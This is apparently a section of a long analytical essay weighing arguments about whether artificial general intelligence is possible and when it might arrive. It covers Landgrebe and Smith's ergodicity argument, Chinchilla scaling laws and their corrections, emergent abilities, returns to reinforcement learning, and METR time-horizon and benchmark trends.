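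Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. If you start with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. They average £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. The typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. After a hundred rounds the average wealth across all possible outcomes is about £13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence.

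A machine could learn how this gamble works, because the rule never changes. A program given the results of a few hundred rounds could work out both factors and the odds, and then calculate that most players will be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

### From ergodicity to impossibility

The connection to machine learning is that its mathematical guarantees assume new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, and under that assumption statisticians can show that its error on new examples will probably be low too. A change in the distribution is called distribution shift. For example, a bank might train a program to assess loans using data from ten years of low interest rates, and then use it after rates have tripled. The program's accuracy on the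 old loans doesn't guarantee anything about its accuracy on the new ones.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Human intelligence and the environment it works in are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
2. If a process is non-ergodic, the situations that a machine meets after training will differ from those it was trained on.
3. If they differ, good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.
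4. So no machine will match human intelligence.

Step 2 doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose a bag contains one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and each player draws a coin and tosses it forever. Across all players half the tosses are heads, but each player sees only heads or only tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet it is easy to learn, because after one toss a player can predict all the others. Distribution shift can also happen in a regular process. A program trained on July weather will do badly in January, although the seasons repeat every year.

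We could replace the claim about ergodicity with the true claim that people keep encountering new situations. The larger gap is between steps 3 and 4, because something can work without a guarantee that it will. No theorem guarantees that someone who learned to drive in Leeds can drive in Naples, but most people manage it.

People also learn from a limited past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. This seems exaggerated, since evolution and upbringing prepare people for a great deal, and people often do badly when conditions change, as investors do in a financial crisis. But Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so if the brain has this ability, they must accept that a physical system can have it. They would still need to show that no artificial system could acquire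 it.

They answer that nobody can obtain a model of the brain. But evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and developers don't need a model of the brain to train a network. A machine could also match what a brain does without resembling it. In a related criticism of the book, Rapaport argued that Landgrebe and Smith show only that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and that they haven't ruled out other kinds of theory. He added that a perfect theory of the mind may be unnecessary. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2026 that they don't think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as wholes. That prediction about future mathematicians may be true, but they haven't proved it.

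### Networks that can represent anything

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for the opposite view. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in several versions around 1989. You can draw any smooth curve as accurately as you like with enough short straight lines. Similarly, a neural network with one layer of units between input and output can get as close as you like to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, provided it has enough units and their response function isn't a polynomial. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

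Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and gives no reason to think that training will find it. This objection is correct and important. A library containing every possible book would include a cure for every curable disease, but no one could find it. They also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions over bounded inputs, whereas in real life the range of situations is open and the right response keeps changing. This is less convincing, because people also take in a limited amount of information, and a fixed function can respond differently as circumstances change if its input includes the whole recent past. For example, it can give a different answer to "How are you?" on the day of a funeral.

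They agree that the capacity to represent the right function isn't the bottleneck. Guerzhoy reaches a similar view after sorting well-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they rely on. Many that seem to be about what language models could ever compute or represent are really about whether models can learn it from a feasible amount of data.

The other argument relies on Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that simulating a brain this way would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect simulation of a brain, but the argument from Deutsch's principle doesn't need one. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce the history of one brain and couldn't predict an open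 environment. But the original brain couldn't predict its environment perfectly either, and a simulation that coped with surprises as well as that brain did would already be generally intelligent.

### Learning in unfamiliar settings

The argument from distribution shift is more plausible as a claim about present methods, and experiments can test it in that form. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with word sequences absent from their training data. They presumably mean new kinds of problem, because the literal prediction is already false. Almost every long question people type is a new sequence, and language models answer many of them sensibly.

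They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave puzzles to several language models trained to reason step by step. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A model from the AI company Anthropic nearly always solved it with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suggested that this version of the river-crossing puzzle is rare on the web, so the model had probably seen few examples of it. With enough discs, every model failed completely, even when the researchers supplied the method.

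Critics pointed out that ten discs require 1,023 moves, which the models had to write out in full, and that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The experiment is decent evidence that familiarity with a puzzle helped those models a lot, but it can't establish a permanent limit.

Another possible weakness is that most AI agents learn only during training, whereas people go on learning from their surroundings, as Chen notes. A language model can use new information in its prompt, but this doesn't change its parameters. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared learning from a prompt with further training, using facts about made-up things. When the prompt included a fact such as "gorps are more dangerous than wibs", models could usually work out that wibs are less dangerous than gorps. They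 often couldn't when they had learned the fact through further training.

Researchers at MIT tried to improve this in the same year with a system called SEAL. A language model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, then trains on the notes. The researchers rewarded it for writing notes that helped it answer questions later without the passage. This raised its accuracy from about a third to 47%. But as the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, which is still a problem for methods of this kind. These were small experiments, though, and the improvement shows that how well a model learns after training depends partly on the method, which developers can change.

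Landgrebe and Smith concede that poor results of this sort wouldn't prove their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A flawed or failed benchmark shows only that a particular test or system fell short. They also acknowledge that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

### What a failed proof leaves open

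None of this shows that people can build AGI by training, since a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. Guerzhoy says that he hasn't proved the opposite of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion, and that we may never find an inductive bias suitable for AGI.

Guerzhoy's one positive argument is that people exist. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, he thinks that either producing them is a tractable problem or something exponentially unlikely happened here. We can't dismiss the second possibility, because we could only be here to ask the question if such creatures had arisen. Evolution also didn't learn from a collection of text. The argument makes a general proof of impossibility less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that any method will work with the resources people have. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a machine with human-level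 language, they will do so before anyone proves that such a machine is possible.

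## Do scaling laws predict general intelligence?

Developers have gone ahead without a proof, encouraged by their own experiments. As they train larger language models on more text, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which they can estimate from small models before paying for a large one. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Scaling laws provide the main quantitative argument for the continuation premise, that present methods will keep improving until they reach general intelligence.

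### How researchers fit a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. An average loss of 1.97 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−1.97), or about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then looked for the constants that brought this formula closest to the final losses:

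L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the terms mean the following.

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and found that these constants fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The corrected values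 are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, the large model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and to hypothetical models with ten and a hundred times as many parameters (N) and tokens (D). Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so multiplying both N and D by ten takes a hundred times as much compute.

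| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | 0.030 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 4%, though this removes more than half of the excess over the irreducible loss. The second hundredfold increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first.

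A small difference in loss can still come with a large difference in test scores. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by less than 0.03. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

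### How far one can extrapolate

The formula successfully predicted Chinchilla's performance, even though Chinchilla was much larger than any of the models used to fit it. But Chinchilla also overturned an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's group erred by extrapolating from the early part of training instead of from finished runs.

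The advice to increase parameters and data equally has held up better than the formula's exact predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of data to parameters stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicted the losses of larger models less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

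Careful experiments help researchers find accurate scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, but they saw a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256, even from models with as few as 4 million parameters. However, they warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate.

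The floor, E, is especially uncertain because nobody has trained a model that reaches it. The correction changed E by 0.12, which is more than the reduction in loss that the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in Chinchilla's compute. The remaining distance to E is therefore only an uncertain estimate of how far models are from perfect prediction, and it does not measure how far they are from general intelligence.

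### From loss to ability

The argument that scale will produce general intelligence can be set out like this:

1. As developers add parameters and data, a model's loss falls predictably.
2. As the loss falls, the model gains abilities, and at some loss it matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.
3. Developers can reach that loss.
4. So, if they keep going, they will produce general intelligence.

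Step 1 is well supported within limits. Step 2 links loss to abilities, and a formula that predicts only loss can't establish that link. Step 3 depends partly on whether there is enough data, power and money.

The premise combines the claim that lower loss usually brings more ability with the much stronger claim that it eventually brings all the abilities people have. There is good evidence for the first claim. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Among models with the same training data and design, a small one trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same scores if their losses were equal. More recent work, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on, found that this also holds when the designs differ, as long as the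 training data is the same.

This makes loss a useful summary of an existing model, but it is harder to predict the score of a model whose loss is lower than any measured so far. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

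A larger model can score lower than a smaller one because it has learned familiar patterns too well. For example, when asked to end a famous proverb with a different word, it may be more likely to give the usual ending. Other irregularities come from the experiments. One reading test seemed to show no trend in one group of models only because their losses were too similar, and a trend appeared in a group with a wider range of losses.

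A study at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks directly from compute, with the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the fraction of questions the model gets right, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the training compute. A and α are different for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −log Q on some benchmark. A model that scores 50% would then rise to 71%, 84% and 92% with successive tenfold increases. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by nearly six on a set of school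 maths problems.

These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters, and chose well-known benchmarks. Commercial models differ in many more ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar pretraining compute can perform very differently because of later training. Predictions across larger gaps in compute have sometimes worked too. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

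But a good fit of this kind can't show that models will eventually master a benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right, so their formula always approaches 100%. Another formula could fit the same scores and level off at 90%. Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mistakes, but no one could tell where that ceiling was until scores came close to it.

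### Abilities that appear suddenly

If some abilities appear without warning, the smooth curves are less useful for predicting what future models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

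In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in the model's score.

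All-or-nothing scoring explains some sudden jumps in ability, but not all. Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on MMLU until their loss fell to about 2.2. The same was true when they measured the probability each model gave to the right option, a measure with no all-or-nothing threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps and leave others.

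Even where a smoother measure exists, it may not help a forecaster. Wei and colleagues had noticed that models were becoming less wrong on six tasks before their scores improved, but this didn't indicate when the scores would rise sharply. People also often care about the all-or-nothing result. In accounting, for example, a figure with 95% of its digits right is of little use.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines why test scores are much harder to predict than loss. Part of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that the score depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more.

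Because abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, present failures are weaker evidence against scaling. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with about three times as many parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed. GPT-3's failure therefore didn't show that such models couldn't do the task. But the scaling laws hadn't predicted PaLM's success, and it is similarly uncertain whether larger models will be able to do what today's models can't.

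### What perfect prediction would require

The stronger half of the bridging premise is easiest to defend for a predictor with no excess loss, meaning one that predicts every kind of text as well as the available information allows. To predict the name at the end of a detective story, it would have to work out who did it. To predict a web page that lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, it would have to factor the numbers, which people can't do in their heads. Predicting this well would therefore require some abilities far beyond ours.

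Predicting text perfectly might not require all human abilities. A perfect predictor could predict what people write about tying shoelaces but might be unable to control a pair of hands. It would also predict people's mistakes. It would continue a confused student's essay in a confused way, and developers would need some other method to get its best answer. If AGI means matching people at cognitive tasks, the inability to control hands matters less than whether text contains enough evidence about how people think.

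The bigger difficulty is that models never reach the limit, and a model can come very close to it while lacking an important ability. Suppose that one token in a million depends on the ability to find original proofs, and that this ability lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. It would then lower the average loss by only 0.000002. By the corrected formula, developers would need more than 10²⁷ times Chinchilla's compute to bring a model's loss that close to the limit. Until then, a low average loss couldn't guarantee that the model could find original proofs.

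Models may well learn to find proofs much sooner, because abilities overlap and a model that has learned algebra and logic for other reasons is already closer to doing so. But this is a hypothesis about how models learn, and it isn't part of the loss formula. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020, gives the extreme example of a program that only counts which words follow which. With an absurdly large internet to copy from, the program could perhaps win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet it couldn't generalise beyond its data. Nobody could build such a program or Block's machine, but the example shows that low loss on familiar text is different from the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

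### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from methods that the loss formula doesn't describe. In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem and gives an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers can also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more compute per question.

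OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made both methods prominent. It scored 74% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published graphs showing that accuracy rose fairly steadily as it multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one of its models from 16% to 71% on the same competition. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It scored 37% on the AIME, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87%.

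These results weaken the link between loss and ability. Two models can have the same loss after their initial training on text and then differ greatly in what they can do. This supports the expectation that AI will improve, because developers have another way to improve it. But the long record of predictable losses now covers only the initial stage of training.

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to attempt it repeatedly. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Krajewski and colleagues found a scaling law for repeated attempts at programming problems, and further attempts helped more when the model had been trained more. However, somebody has to recognise the correct attempt, so Pfister and Jud's objection to trial and error applies here too.

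Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. If this holds generally, the initial training sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. But the experiments used little reinforcement learning by later standards, and raising a model's success rate from one in 200 attempts to nine in ten would be a large practical gain even with such a ceiling.

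### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning yields poor returns. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, a hundred times more reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord compared the graphs' slopes and estimated that reinforcement learning would have needed about 10,000 times more compute for the same gain. Using estimates of how reasoning compares with initial training, he concluded that developers would have to increase reinforcement learning about a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in initial training.

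Ord attributes the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning having started from a tiny share of the budget. A company that already spends £100 million on a model can easily raise a cost of £1,000 to £1 million, but raising it another thousandfold, to £1 billion, isn't easy. He also points out that a model gets feedback on every token in initial training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

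One reply is that the slope for o1 comes from one early method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared many versions of reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Scores followed an S-shaped curve, and the researchers could predict the later part of a very long run from the earlier part. Some methods levelled off at higher scores than others, so a better method can raise the final score as well as reduce the computing needed to reach a given score. But scores on an S-shaped curve still level off, which is partly what Ord expects.

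Costs also fall. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with an existing model has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. If the price fell tenfold each year, then in three years a thousand times as much reasoning would cost what the original amount costs now. Ord's estimate of the returns may still hold at a fixed level of efficiency, but it isn't enough by itself to predict how fast models will improve.

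### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised reliance on scaling since well before these methods appeared. In an October 2025 keynote described by R&D World, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Both describe past trends that may not continue. He cited two 2025 models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as disappointments. He thinks the underlying problem is that neural networks cope badly with distribution shift, and that more data won't fix this. He says he first wrote about the problem in 1998. He recommends systems that combine several specialised parts.

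Marcus was right that scaling laws aren't laws of nature, and he had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. But a disappointing release is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements from 2026 that are hard to reconcile with a general halt in progress, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI. Many of the manuscripts have computer-checkable proofs, and OpenAI has warned that those without them could contain errors.

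Marcus could answer that these systems owe much to reinforcement learning and to programs that check their work, so they are closer to the hybrids he recommends than to a language model that has only been scaled up. He could add that mathematics and programming suit this approach unusually well because a computer can check the results. These are fair objections to the claim that scaling up the initial training is enough, but weaker objections to the continuation premise, because present methods now include reinforcement learning and checking programs.

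Yann LeCun's criticism is more specific to language models. One of his arguments is that they produce one token at a time, so errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 10,000 tokens will stay on course only about once in 22,000 tries. The arithmetic is correct, but models have since produced correct solutions after reasoning of this length far more often than that. So either unrecoverable errors are much rarer than 0.1% per token, or models can notice and correct most of their mistakes, as people do when they write long proofs.

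LeCun also argues that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. By one of his estimates, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, as much data as the text used to train a large model. The former OpenAI recruit replies in the essay that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from the age of 19 months, became highly intelligent without most of this data. The example suggests that the amount of visual data isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough, because Keller could still touch and move things. Developers now train many models on images and video too, though LeCun thinks machines will need a different architecture to learn from them properly.

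Defenders of scaling have had mixed results too. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that he is "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expects it within a couple of years. He has a financial interest in this being true, and he admits that models still fail at some very basic tasks. Progress in 2025 and 2026 supports his view that models would keep improving, but it gives less support to the older idea that developers only had to make models bigger, because developers also changed how they trained them.

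### The missing number

Genewein and colleagues say that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in abilities, exponential growth or anything in between. The loss formula doesn't show which, because a 0.01 fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in abilities. Scaling laws therefore give good reason to expect further investment to bring further improvement, at least for a few more increases as large as those developers have already made, but much weaker reason to expect any particular ability by a particular time.

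The continuation premise also requires the improvement to go far enough, but none of the laws gives the loss, or the amount of reinforcement learning, at which a model would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters who extrapolate to AGI have to get that threshold from somewhere else. Cotra based hers on estimates of the brain's computation, while others compare models with people directly on tests and on longer pieces of work.

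## Do rising test scores and longer tasks point to general intelligence?

Forecasters can avoid choosing a threshold for loss by measuring what models do instead. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists several measures of AI's abilities that have grown exponentially and concludes: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." In other words, AGI is probably only a few years away. Hanania himself prefers to look at market indicators. The critic's argument can be set out like this:

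1. The measured ability of AI systems has risen steadily for years.
2. It will go on rising at about the same rate.
3. General intelligence lies at some point on this line.
4. So machines will become generally intelligent, around the date when the line reaches that point.

Step 2 is the continuation premise plus a claim about pace. Step 3 depends on the assumption that the tests measure the abilities that make up general intelligence, which could be false even if every measurement is accurate.

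### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is measured in time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

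METR first hires professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Failed attempts don't count. On the longer sets of tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so a model that succeeds half the time isn't obviously doing worse than they did.

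A model then attempts each task several times, a program scores the results, and METR fits this curve to them:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where the terms mean the following.

- p is the probability that the model succeeds.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
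- σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.86 (with natural logarithms). It will succeed at 88% of six-minute tasks, 80% of twelve-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The horizon also averages over very uneven performance. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. It wants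 tasks whose later steps depend on what happened earlier.

### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
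| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

Anthropic makes the Claude models. The first five values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

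METR warns that these tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the others take. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, researchers can learn little from its results about where it would start to fail.

Estimates for a single model are very uncertain. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom, a difference of more than two doublings. Kwa and colleagues are more confident about the trend, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. But the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days.

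Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that multiplying the human time by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Models find 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier stretch in 2024 and early 2025, which probably makes the 89-day figure look a little better than it should. But growth has stayed fast since then. The time horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. That is four doublings in 13 months, or one about every 100 days.

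### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. That is 125 times 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. The table counts from March 2026 and uses three doubling times: METR's for the period since 2024, the four months that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026, and METR's for the period since 2019. The last column starts from a horizon of four hours at 80% success, which the technology writer Ramez Naam gives for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

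| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 4 months | summer 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 196 days | end of 2029 | start of 2031 |

The choice of doubling time alone moves the date by about two years, and requiring 80% success adds six months to a year. The calculation also assumes that the starting value is right and the rate stays constant.

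So far, people who expected slower growth have mostly been wrong. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it will reach that length in spring 2027. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and wrote a month later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Another group measured the horizon of models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning, and its median forecast was that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's 2026 model, though the tests were almost too easy to give an estimate.

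Past underestimates don't show that the rate will hold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. This is close to Ord's objection. Genewein and colleagues also think present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown in its data. But it also points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where such a curve would level off.

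Even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't give a date for AGI, because no task length marks the point where general intelligence begins. A threshold of one working year is just a round number. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. They also remark that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which no number of doublings would reach.

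### Epoch's index and two hard exams

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests than METR's measure. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model that together best explain all the scores. Chess ratings work similarly, and can compare two players who have never met if they have played some of the same opponents. In both systems, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 150 isn't 20% more intelligent than one that scores 125.

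By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every four months, which agrees with the middle row of the table. This is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the models METR had tested.

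METR estimates that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Naam notes that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't easily check how much of that acceleration came from AI-assisted research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

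Scores on individual exams have risen even more quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in many FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't quite comparable, but these changes are too small to explain most of the rise.

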